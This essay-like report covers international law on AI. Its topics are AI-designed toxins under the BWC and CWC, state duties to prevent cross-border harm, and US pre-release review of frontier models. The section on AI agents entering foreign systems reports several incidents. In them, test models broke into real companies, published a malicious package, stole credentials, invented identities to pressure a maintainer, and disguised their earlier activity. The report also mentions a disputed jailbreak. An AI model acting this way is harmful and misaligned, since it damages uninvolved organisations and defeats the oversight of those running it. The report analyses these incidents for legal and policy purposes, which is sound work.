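The BWC and the CWC both cover a poisonous protein that a state designs with an AI model and produces for use in war, even if the protein does not exist in nature. In 2011 the BWC Review Conference declared that Article I covers all "naturally or artificially created or altered" agents and toxins, as well as their components. This rules out the argument that the protein is not a toxin because no organism has ever made it. Even if that argument succeeded, the protein would still be a toxic chemical under the CWC, whose definition applies regardless of a chemical's origin.

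The model that designed the protein is not a weapon under either treaty. Besides agents and toxins, the BWC bans equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes, but the model helps invent a toxin, not use it. The CWC's equipment clause is even narrower, covering only equipment specifically designed for use directly in connection with employing chemical munitions and devices. The model isn't a precursor either, because a precursor has to be a chemical reactant.

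The CWC's definition of a production facility comes closest to covering software, because it includes any equipment used in the final stage of making certain chemicals. Software that ran an automated laboratory might arguably count as part of that equipment. But the definition excludes facilities with the capacity to make less than a tonne of the most tightly controlled chemicals, so it would not cover a small automated laboratory making them.

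A state could break both treaties by using an AI model to design weapons, because both forbid developing them. If it trained a model solely to design nerve agents for its army, the project would be hard to describe as anything but weapons development. It is less clear when development begins, since neither treaty lists research among the forbidden activities. A state could do much of the design work on a computer, stop before making anything and call the whole project research.

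OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a group of scientific advisers, cites a well-known study in which researchers used a commercial drug-discovery model to generate tens of thousands of molecules that the model predicted would be highly toxic, some of them related to known chemical weapons. Whether such work counts as developing weapons depends largely on its purpose. The researchers wanted to warn others about misuse, so they were not developing weapons, but an army that generated the same list to choose a weapon from it probably would be.

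The table applies the two treaties to the invented case.

| What is at issue | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| The toxin, made for an attack | Prohibited | A chemical weapon, whether or not it is on a list |
| A few milligrams of it, made to test an antidote | Allowed as protection | Allowed as protection |
| A computer file that describes it | Not a toxin, but writing it may be part of developing one | Not a chemical, but the same applies |
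| The AI model | Not a weapon | Not a weapon |
| A state knowingly helping an attacker to design it | Prohibited as assistance | Prohibited as assistance |

### The duties not to assist and to prevent

Both treaties also restrict the help a state may give to others. According to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, Article III forbids states to "in any way assist, encourage or induce" anyone to make or acquire biological weapons. The BWC Review Conference reads this as covering any recipient, including groups within a country. A government that knowingly gave a terrorist group access to an AI model so that the group could design a toxin would violate the article, even though the model is not a weapon.

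The harder case is when a private company sells access to a general-purpose model without knowing that a customer is planning an attack. The sale is not an act of the state, and the BWC does not bind the company. But Article IV requires each state to take any measures necessary to "prohibit and prevent" the development of biological weapons on its territory. A government that knows a model gives substantial help with making toxins, and that anyone can use it anonymously, would find it difficult to argue that Article IV does not require it to act.

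But Article IV leaves the choice of measures to each state. The 2011 review conference recommended criminal laws, secure laboratories, export controls and codes of conduct, but no controls on software. A state that punished people for using toxins as weapons but did not regulate AI companies could therefore claim to have complied. Article IV gives governments a good legal reason to regulate AI models that can design toxins, but it does not clearly require any particular safeguard, such as testing a model before release.

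The CWC is more specific about private conduct. Article VII, reproduced in Alva Myrdal Centre's *CWC*, requires each state to make it a crime for people or companies on its territory to do anything the treaty forbids states to do. Since states may not assist in developing chemical weapons, a company that knowingly helped a customer to design one should face prosecution, but the rule does little about a company that is merely careless.

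Some governments would also resist strict controls on access. Article X of the BWC protects the exchange of knowledge and technology for peaceful purposes, and the 2011 conference repeated that states should not use Article III to restrict that exchange. A country whose scientists could not use a foreign biology model might cite Article X, and the supplier's government would have to show that the restriction was aimed at weapons. The BWC's parties were still negotiating limits on transfers in August 2026.

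### How Novichok agents joined the lists

The CWC's three lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine much of what states must declare and inspectors must check, but not what counts as a chemical weapon. The history of Novichok agents, nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed during the Cold War, illustrates the difference.

In March 2018 someone used a Novichok agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Novichok agents were not then on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists, but the one used in Salisbury was already a chemical weapon under the treaty because its only purpose was to poison people.

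The treaty has a simplified procedure for changing the lists without ratification by each government. If the OPCW's Executive Council recommends a change and no party objects within 90 days, the change is approved. Otherwise the decision goes to a conference of all the parties. In November 2019 the conference agreed by consensus to add two families of Novichok agents, proposed by the United States, Canada and the Netherlands, along with chemicals proposed by Russia. These were the first additions to the lists since the treaty took effect in 1997.

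The additions took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. Since then, states have had to declare facilities that make these chemicals and open them to inspection. The chemicals also count towards the one-tonne limit on each state's total holdings of chemicals on Schedule 1, the strictest list.

Updating the lists this way works for a known threat with a few variants, particularly because one entry can cover a family of related chemicals, including some that nobody has made. It would not work for tens of thousands of candidates from an AI model. Most of them would probably be impossible to make, too unstable to use or less toxic than predicted. Publishing a list of the most promising ones would also help anyone looking for a new weapon. Because the general-purpose criterion covers all of them anyway, states can reserve the lists for the chemicals that inspectors most need to look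 for.

### What the biological convention's parties have agreed

The BWC has no lists of this kind. Its parties keep it up to date by recording shared understandings at their review conferences. In 1986, when genetic engineering was the main worry, they declared that Article I applied to all such developments. Article I does not mention using biological weapons, so in 1996 the parties declared in the review conference's *Final Document* that any use inconsistent with peaceful purposes is "effectively a violation" of the article.

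These declarations carry more legal weight than the national position papers on cyber operations. The parties adopt them by consensus, so they are good evidence of a later agreement about what the treaty means. The 2011 declaration also extends Article I to developments in "other fields of science relevant to the Convention". That wording is broad enough to include computer science, although it doesn't make a computer program a biological agent.

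This method is weak because one government can stop it. At the 2022 conference, a committee spent 11 meetings reviewing the treaty article by article, but the BWC Review Conference's *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) records that it could not reach consensus. OpenAI released ChatGPT two days after that conference opened, so the parties have not agreed on a full declaration since generative AI came into wide use. The earlier understandings remain valid, but none of them defines what the duty to prevent requires of a state whose companies build AI models.

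### What the treaty bodies said about AI in 2025 and 2026

A group of 15 OPCW advisers from universities, industry and the organisation's scientific board spent 2025 studying the subject. In March 2026 the group reported that AI tools could reduce the time and expertise needed to design or modify toxic chemicals. Some suppliers offer these tools with little or no check on who uses them. The group was also concerned about automated laboratories that customers operate over the internet. Authorities that mainly monitor purchases may miss a customer who never buys ingredients or equipment.

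The OPCW group made 16 recommendations, none of which involves changing the definition of a chemical weapon. The group wants the OPCW to keep a list of companies that sell AI design tools, talk to them about the treaty, and identify signs of misuse that national authorities can recognise, such as unusual patterns of queries. It also discusses identity checks, filters that block attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and tests for dangerous capabilities before a model's release. The idea of pre-release testing comes from proposals for biological models, and the group describes it only as a possible measure for suppliers of chemical tools.

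The advisers' emphasis seems right. The legal definition already covers a new nerve agent, so the practical problem is noticing that someone is designing one. But the recommendations do not bind states or companies.

The BWC has no comparable organisation, and its parties have been trying to create one in stages. A working group set up in 2022 spent 2025 drafting, but SIPRI reports that procedural deadlocks stopped it from adopting a substantive report that year. When it met again in August 2026, its Brazilian chair, Frederico Meyer, mentioned recent reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He warned that "a gap may emerge" between such capabilities and governments' ability to understand and control them, according to CBW Events' *WG9* (2026), one of its daily reports on the talks.

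The draft would create a standing process for reviewing science and technology. By the end of the August session, the parties had agreed on the topics for its review group and the make-up of a smaller reporting committee. They had agreed at least informally on 93.5% of the whole text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The draft was further from completion than that figure suggests, because the chair had set aside the dispute over when the new bodies would need consensus. If every finding on AI needed every party's approval, the review group could be as easy to block as the review conferences.

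The working group had five days of formal talks left, in December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The next review conference is in 2027 and the one after that is in 2032, so if the parties decide in 2027 to start work, they might have nothing to adopt until 2032.

### How to prove what a toxin was for

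The general-purpose criterion covers almost any new poison, but it makes an accusation hard to prove. An inspector who finds an unfamiliar toxin has to identify it and also work out why someone made it, whereas identifying a banned type of landmine is enough.

The quantity of an agent can help show why someone has it. A laboratory that tests gas masks may need a few grams of a nerve agent, but it would struggle to explain 50 kilograms. Quantity is less useful evidence for bacteria, because someone can grow a large stock from a small sample. A toxin that exists only as a design on a computer has no quantity to measure, so evidence of purpose has to come from sources such as emails, budgets and the questions people asked the AI model.

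Those records may be ambiguous. Drug companies predict which molecules are toxic so they can discard them, and a weapons designer could use the same predictions to decide which to keep. The signs of misuse that the OPCW's advisers propose would give investigators a reason to ask questions, but an unusual query alone is weak evidence of a weapons programme.

The CWC at least provides for verification. States must declare relevant chemicals and facilities, the OPCW inspects them, and any party can request a surprise inspection of another. States can still hide a great deal. Syria joined the treaty in 2013. In November 2026, the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said her teams had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in Syria that the Assad government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical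 Weapons* (2026).

The BWC had 189 members in 2025, according to the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty, then broke it by running a large secret biological weapons programme, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. Talks on a verification system collapsed in 2001. The working group put verification back on the agenda, but in August 2026 the United States was still questioning references to "legally-binding" measures.

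At the UN General Assembly in 2025, the United States encouraged other countries to join an American-led initiative to use AI for verification, according to SIPRI. AI might help analysts spot suspicious patterns in published research or trade data, but the BWC's parties would still have to grant inspectors the right to enter a laboratory or read a company's records.

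## AI agents that enter foreign computer systems, and the duty to prevent harm

In July 2026 Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 cybersecurity tests for cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. OpenAI had just disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic found three cases, then a fourth in August. In all four, Claude had broken into the computers of real organisations that had no part in the test.

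Private companies ran these tests outside any armed conflict, so international humanitarian law and the duty to review weapons do not apply. If a victim is in another country, its government has to rely on general international law. It could argue that the developer's home state is responsible for the intrusion, or that the home state should have done more to prevent it.

### What the models did

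The company Irregular built the tests as "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

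In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It noted in its written reasoning that the company was real, but continued the attack. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

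Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans packages for malware. The package sent that company's credentials to Claude, which used them to enter more of the company's systems.

Anthropic first called these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, because Claude had mistaken the real internet for part of the simulation. In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation, and it now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing and were reckless about possible harm. When researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through its run and added clearer signs that the internet was real, it usually kept attacking unless the proof was unambiguous. The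 new explanation matters legally because a developer or regulator can plan for a known tendency more easily than for a one-off configuration error.

Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), an error by Meta's testing partner had given a model unintended internet access, and Meta said the model "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service". On 18 September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, during tests that Irregular ran. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Gemini stopped once it had identified the companies as real.

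Anthropic did not name the victims' countries, but in another case the victim was German. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* that researchers found more than 15,000 edits by OpenAI agents on DseWiki, a German programming wiki. The agents made the edits in May and June, and nobody detected them until late August.

### Whether a state is responsible for the test

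A state is responsible for what its own organs do. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, it is responsible for private conduct only in limited cases, mainly when it instructs, directs or controls that conduct. The International Court of Justice interprets control strictly, requiring the state to have effective control of the particular operation.

Nothing in the companies' accounts suggests that the US government directed the break-ins. Even a law requiring companies to test their models before release would not make the government responsible under this rule, because such a law would not order them to enter a foreign company's database.

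On 28 July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, noticed unusual data leaving its own systems during a cybersecurity test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press a project maintainer to approve it. A maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters against cyberattacks.

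Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* argues that the actions of AI agents are "not directly attributable to a state". That is reasonable for a company's agent but too broad for AISI's. A government that launches a drone is responsible for its flight even if it strays over a border, and software that officials run on government machines is hard to distinguish from such a drone. AISI's staff did not intend the agents to deceive anyone, but under the 2001 articles on state responsibility, an organ's conduct is attributed to the state even when the organ exceeds its instructions. Intent may still matter in deciding whether the state broke a rule, because some rules forbid only deliberate acts.

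### Whether the intrusion breached sovereignty

Sovereignty includes a state's exclusive authority over its own territory. Governments disagree about whether sovereignty is itself a rule that a cyber intrusion can breach, or only a principle behind more specific rules. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes a trade-off in which such a rule protects a state from foreign intrusions but restricts its own operations abroad.

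Suppose the maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive lives in France. France has said that a state may breach French sovereignty merely by penetrating French systems without authorisation. Britain has denied since 2018 that a separate rule of this kind exists for cyber operations. In its view, an intrusion below the level of force is unlawful mainly if it coerces another state in matters that state is free to decide, and AISI's test coerced no government. The *Tallinn Manual* takes a middle position, judging a breach by physical damage, loss of function or interference with government functions. Because the maintainer rejected the code, Britain would probably not have breached French sovereignty by the Manual's standard, and perhaps not by France's either.

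This dispute matters less for the companies' tests. Most of the manual's experts thought that only a state can violate sovereignty, so if nobody can attribute the intrusion to the United States, the victim's government needs a rule that required the United States to prevent it.

### Where a duty to prevent harm comes from

In 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters near the Greek island of Corfu. Nobody proved who had laid them, but in *Corfu Channel* (1949) the ICJ held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and did not warn the ships. The Court relied on every state's obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights.

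The duty covers only harm that a state "knowingly" allows from its territory, which would have helped the United States in early 2026. Control over territory does not by itself prove that a state knew what was happening there, and even Anthropic did not know that its tests had reached real companies. The defence would be weaker for a similar test in 2027, because four companies and a British agency have now published warnings. But knowing that tests can go wrong is still different from knowing about a specific danger, such as the minefield in the Corfu Channel case.

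Timing is a further difficulty. Under the non-binding UN cyber norms, states should take reasonable steps to end harmful activity under way on their territory. Claude's runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Anthropic discovered some of them only months later. The two organisations it initially managed to reach had noticed nothing. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* predicts that AI will make intrusions even harder for victim states to detect. A duty to end an attack does little good if nobody learns of the attack until it is over, so protecting victims requires a duty that applies earlier.

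The *Trail Smelter* arbitration is a better precedent for that. A smelter in British Columbia sent sulphur fumes across the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. In 1941 the tribunal held that a state may not permit the use of its territory to cause such injury in another state, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. Canada was responsible for failing to prevent the harm, even though a private company owned the smelter.

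The 2026 incidents might not meet the tribunal's standard of harm. Stolen credentials and a few hundred rows of data are serious for the company concerned, but much less serious than years of damage to farmland. The case would be much stronger if an agent shut down a foreign hospital or power grid. Even then, compensation would be uncertain. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) finds the law on liability and remedies for AI harms across borders particularly underdeveloped. For now, a company whose database Claude entered would probably do better to sue Anthropic in a national court than to ask its government to bring an international claim.

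### Assessing the risk before the activity starts

Argentina sued Uruguay over two pulp mills on the river that forms their border. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the ICJ held that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment when a planned industrial activity may cause significant harm across a border, particularly to a shared resource. The assessment must come before the activity starts, and monitoring must continue afterwards. The Court left the content of the assessment to each state.

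This is the closest that general international law comes to a duty to review an AI model before release. Unlike Article 36, it is a rule of custom and applies whether or not the model is a weapon.

The Court explained the steps in a 2015 judgment about a road that Costa Rica had built along the San Juan River. A state must first check whether the project risks significant harm across the border. If it does, the state must carry out a full assessment, and if that confirms the risk, it must notify and consult the neighbour. Costa Rica breached the duty by skipping the assessment, although Nicaragua failed to prove that the road had caused significant harm, so a state can break this rule even if no harm follows.

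The preliminary check might have missed the problem in Anthropic's tests. An official who asked whether the exercises could affect foreign networks would have been told that the exercises had no internet access. The check would have revealed the problem only if someone had tested the connection. The risk was easier to see at AISI, because its agents had open internet access by design. AISI admits that it had judged this trade-off acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, which amounts to a small impact assessment.

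The ICJ's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change sets a more demanding standard. States must use all means reasonably available to prevent significant harm to the environment, and for climate change the Court called the required diligence "stringent". The more probable and serious the harm, the more a state has to do. Foster's *Stringent due diligence under customary international law* identifies seven elements of this standard. The right-hand column below applies them by analogy to tests of AI agents, which the Court did not discuss.

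| Element of due diligence for the climate | Possible counterpart for tests of AI agents |
|---|---|
| National laws, procedures and enforcement | A legal requirement to isolate test environments, with inspections |
| Actively seeking scientific information | Mandatory reports of intrusions and near misses |
| Relevant international rules and standards | The UN cyber norms and any agreed testing standards |
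| The state's own capabilities | More is due from the United States than from a country with no AI developers |
| Precaution | Safeguards before anyone knows how often agents escape |
| Impact assessment | A check on possible effects abroad before the test begins |
| Notification and consultation | A prompt warning to the victim's government |

None of these measures would be technically difficult for a government with a large AI industry. The more serious the harm, the more diligence each test would require, so a government would need to take far more care with a model that can find new vulnerabilities on its own than with one that can only guess weak passwords.

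### The objection that there is no general duty

The analogy works only if states have a duty to prevent harm outside environmental law, and many lawyers deny that they do. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* (2023) explains that due diligence is a standard for judging how well a state has performed some other obligation, so it applies only where a separate rule creates that obligation. Environmental law contains such a rule, and so does the Genocide Convention. But when the ICJ applied the Convention in 2007, it expressly declined to find a general duty to prevent breaches of international law.

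The precedents are also narrower than their most quoted sentences suggest. Albania had conceded the principle in *Corfu Channel*, so the parties never argued about it. One scholar reads the case as protecting ships' established right of innocent passage. *Pulp Mills* and *Trail Smelter* concern pollution. Of the states that consider due diligence binding in cyberspace, only Costa Rica and Norway invoke the rule against transboundary harm.

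States disagree about whether due diligence in cyberspace is a binding obligation. By 2023 more than 25 had said it was, including Estonia, France, Germany and Japan. Argentina, Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States did not accept such an obligation. If Germany complained about DseWiki, it would be invoking a duty that the United States, OpenAI's home state, does not recognise. Anthropic, Google and Meta are also based in the United States.

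Supporters of a general duty can point to the ICJ's climate opinion, which traced the duty to prevent environmental harm partly to *Corfu Channel*, a case about mines. If a case about mines can support a rule about greenhouse gases, it could support one about computer networks. This is a good argument that the underlying principle is general, but it does not show that states have accepted the detailed duties of assessment and notification for software. Those duties took decades of practice to develop for the environment. Just Security writes that international law "arguably" requires states to take care over AI agents on their territory, and the evidence does not support a much stronger claim.

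Governments could take precautions without settling this. Luo (2026) proposes that states meet whatever due diligence duties they have by regulating companies that supply computing power and cloud services, since these companies can identify customers, keep records and cut off access. That could help against a criminal who rents servers to run an agent. It would have helped less in the 2026 incidents, because the customers were well-known developers running authorised tests, and nobody was watching the agents' behaviour closely enough.

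### Precaution, the right to life and extinction

A much larger claim concerns harm that has not happened. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Advanced AI might cause human extinction, though nobody can say how likely this is.
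2. When harm may be grave and irreversible, scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying preventive measures. This is the precautionary principle.
3. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and covers any threat to humanity's existence.
4. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats by private actors, and precaution extends this obligation to uncertain threats.
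5. States must therefore regulate the development of AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

The first premise is modest, and Druzin and colleagues support it with a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war. But a risk merely above zero is too low a threshold for a legal duty, since almost any powerful technology would meet it. The seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea set a better test in 2011 by requiring precaution where there are "plausible indications" of a risk.

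The 2026 incidents provide some evidence of that kind, because capable agents caused or attempted harm that their operators had not intended. But they are weak evidence about extinction. Anthropic found that its models never pursued a goal beyond the exercise and never tried to hide what they had done. AISI's case is more worrying because the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it, but that agent was also trying to complete its assigned task.

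The second premise is a reasonable guide to policy when one possible outcome is extinction. It is less clear how much a state should give up to avoid a risk of unknown size. Slower AI development might delay a cure by years, and the deaths in the meantime would be irreversible too. Druzin and colleagues reply that the benefits do not justify delaying regulation. That reply works well for light measures such as safety tests, but a long ban on development would need a much stronger case.

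The third premise is the weakest. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the exact legal scope of the precautionary principle remains disputed. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body declined to decide whether it was a rule of general international law, and in 2011 the seabed chamber found only a trend towards making it customary law. The climate opinion treats precaution as one element of due diligence, which falls short of a separate obligation to regulate.

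States have not clearly extended the principle from the environment to every existential threat. Calling it a general principle avoids having to prove state practice, but states would still have to recognise it. The European Parliament invoked precaution for AI and robotics in 2017, which is some support from one region. But the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject, does not specifically address extinction, as Druzin and colleagues themselves point out. If governments thought they already had such a duty, a treaty about AI's risks would have been an obvious place to mention it.

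The best reply drops the third premise. The right to life is already a treaty obligation under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, so it supplies the separate rule that due diligence needs. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, interpreted this right as requiring states to protect people against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including threats from private companies. The Committee also told states to pay due regard to precaution when they protect life from environmental harm. In this version of the argument, precaution helps determine how careful a state must be under an existing duty.

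States often deny that they owe human rights duties to people abroad, which is a problem for most claims about harm across borders. The revised argument also avoids this problem, because extinction would kill a state's own population as well. Foreseeability is still a problem. The Committee's comments are authoritative but not binding, and a government could argue that a threat is not reasonably foreseeable while experts disagree about whether it exists. This argument would be awkward for Britain, whose deputy prime minister told the UN General Assembly in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it, so the treaty duty does not bind one of the two leading AI powers.

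Even if a duty exists, it does not specify what a state must do. A government could choose mandatory testing, licences for developers or limits on particular abilities, and one with only a voluntary testing scheme could claim that it had taken reasonable steps. Druzin and colleagues also think that competition makes it impossible for any state to slow down alone, so it is unclear what the law can require of one state. Under the climate opinion, a state's small share of a global problem does not release it from the duty to prevent harm, and states must make good-faith efforts to agree on collective action. If the same reasoning applied to AI, a government would have to negotiate seriously with its rivals and adopt the safeguards it could manage on its own.

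The revised argument is strongest against a state that has frontier developers on its territory and does nothing. It is much weaker as a basis for requiring a particular test before a model is released. It would also be hard to bring before the Committee, since neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain of violations of the Covenant.

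## Government review of frontier AI models before release in 2026

In June 2026 the government of the United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based, began building a system for examining their most capable models before release. Officials now test some of these models much as a defence ministry tests a weapon before its army uses it. But companies take part voluntarily, and the executive order behind the system does not mention international law.

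### From testing agreements to Executive Order 14409

The government was already testing models when President Trump signed the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. In May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI had by then run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The tests check whether models can help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. Developers also supply versions with weaker safeguards so that testers can measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse.

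The issue became urgent in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos. Anthropic at first gave the model only to a limited group of companies and organisations because it was so good at finding ways into computer systems.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, decides which test results make a model a "covered frontier model". Developers that join the framework can ask whether their model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will use it early.

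The 30-day review takes place before release to those partners, which may be long before the public gets the model. If a company planned to give a model to banks and power companies in March and to everyone else in June, the government would examine it in February. The order does not mention later versions of the same model, so it is unclear whether an update in July would need another review.

The order also leaves the main decision to an intelligence agency, the NSA. CAISI shares some information about models' capabilities with the public, but Gizmodo reported that a directive in June had curbed its role. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It proposes adding federally funded research centres as independent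 assessors. This is sensible because these centres already do classified work and could check the results without publishing the test.

### What the unpublished framework covers

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House did not plan to publish the document, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would get the details. The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared.

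Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed at White House meetings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several parts of the administration review the models. During the 30 days, the models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them. The White House encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. Testing these models gives more relevant results, since an early version may behave differently, but it leaves less time to fix any problems the testers find.

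The framework excludes open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download. This exclusion is hard to defend on safety grounds, because a company can add guardrails to a closed model or switch it off after a problem emerges, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied. If only one kind of model could be reviewed before release, there would be a stronger case for reviewing open models. The exclusion makes more sense as industrial policy, because a delay could hurt American developers of open models while their foreign competitors released models freely.

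Secrecy also affects competition, because a small company that expects to build a covered model next year cannot plan for rules it has never seen. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out of its preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified other possible gaps in July. A major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The review may also come too late, because it starts when a company is ready to share its model and cannot prevent harm that the model causes in earlier tests. The 2026 break-ins happened during testing.

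### Whether the government can block a release

The order gives the government no power to stop a release. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without authority from an existing or new statute, and that courts would have blocked an attempt.

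But section 3(c) limits only section 3, and the government has other powers. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, cites a Bloomberg report that the government had barred Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A service open to the public has foreign users even inside the United States, so an export rule could also end access for Americans.

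The Congressional Research Service compares covered models with dual-use goods, such as lasers and avionics, which have both civilian and military uses. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting states, covers many of these goods. The administration could therefore apply existing export controls to the models without waiting for Congress.

The controls were a response to a disputed "jailbreak", a way to bypass a model's guardrails. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* reports that White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety when officials asked it to fix the problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in three phone calls that the bypass did not let people use the model without its guardrails. Outsiders could not easily judge who was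 right, because the government had published no standard for how serious a bypass must be to justify controls.

The government lifted the restrictions after weeks of negotiation. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* reports that Anthropic agreed to add guardrails against misuse of Fable's hacking abilities. A weapons reviewer can reach a similar result by withholding approval until the developer changes the design.

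Before that dispute was over, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June but released a limited preview instead. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

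### Why critics call it licensing

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". Adam Conner works for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that is highly critical of Trump. It published his longer version of the argument, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner writes that no single step created a licence, but the administration now determines what standards the strongest models must meet, who gets them early and when companies may release them. OpenAI received its request less than two weeks after the public lost access to Anthropic's models, so it had good reason to agree.

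*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already described the June order as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", so this complaint is not merely partisan.

The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* quotes a White House official telling CNBC that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that participation is voluntary. But it also cites CNBC's report that companies will need explicit government approval for their lists of early partners.

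The official is probably right about the law, because a developer that ignored the framework would not break any rule in the order. Conner better describes what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI, but "licensing" makes the arrangement sound more orderly than it is. An applicant for a licence usually knows the criteria and can appeal against a refusal, whereas OpenAI had no published criteria to meet when it agreed to wait.

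Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to create a clear, temporary power to restrict such models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a possible congressional override. Without such limits, he warns, an administration could secretly give one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other.

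### The dispute over British testing

Britain's AISI also tests leading models before release, with the developers' consent. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. According to Stan, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before companies shared the models with partners. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute.

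There is a case for a short delay, since each additional tester is another place a dangerous model could leak from. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones, so a delay in London leaves them exposed to vulnerabilities the institute might have found.

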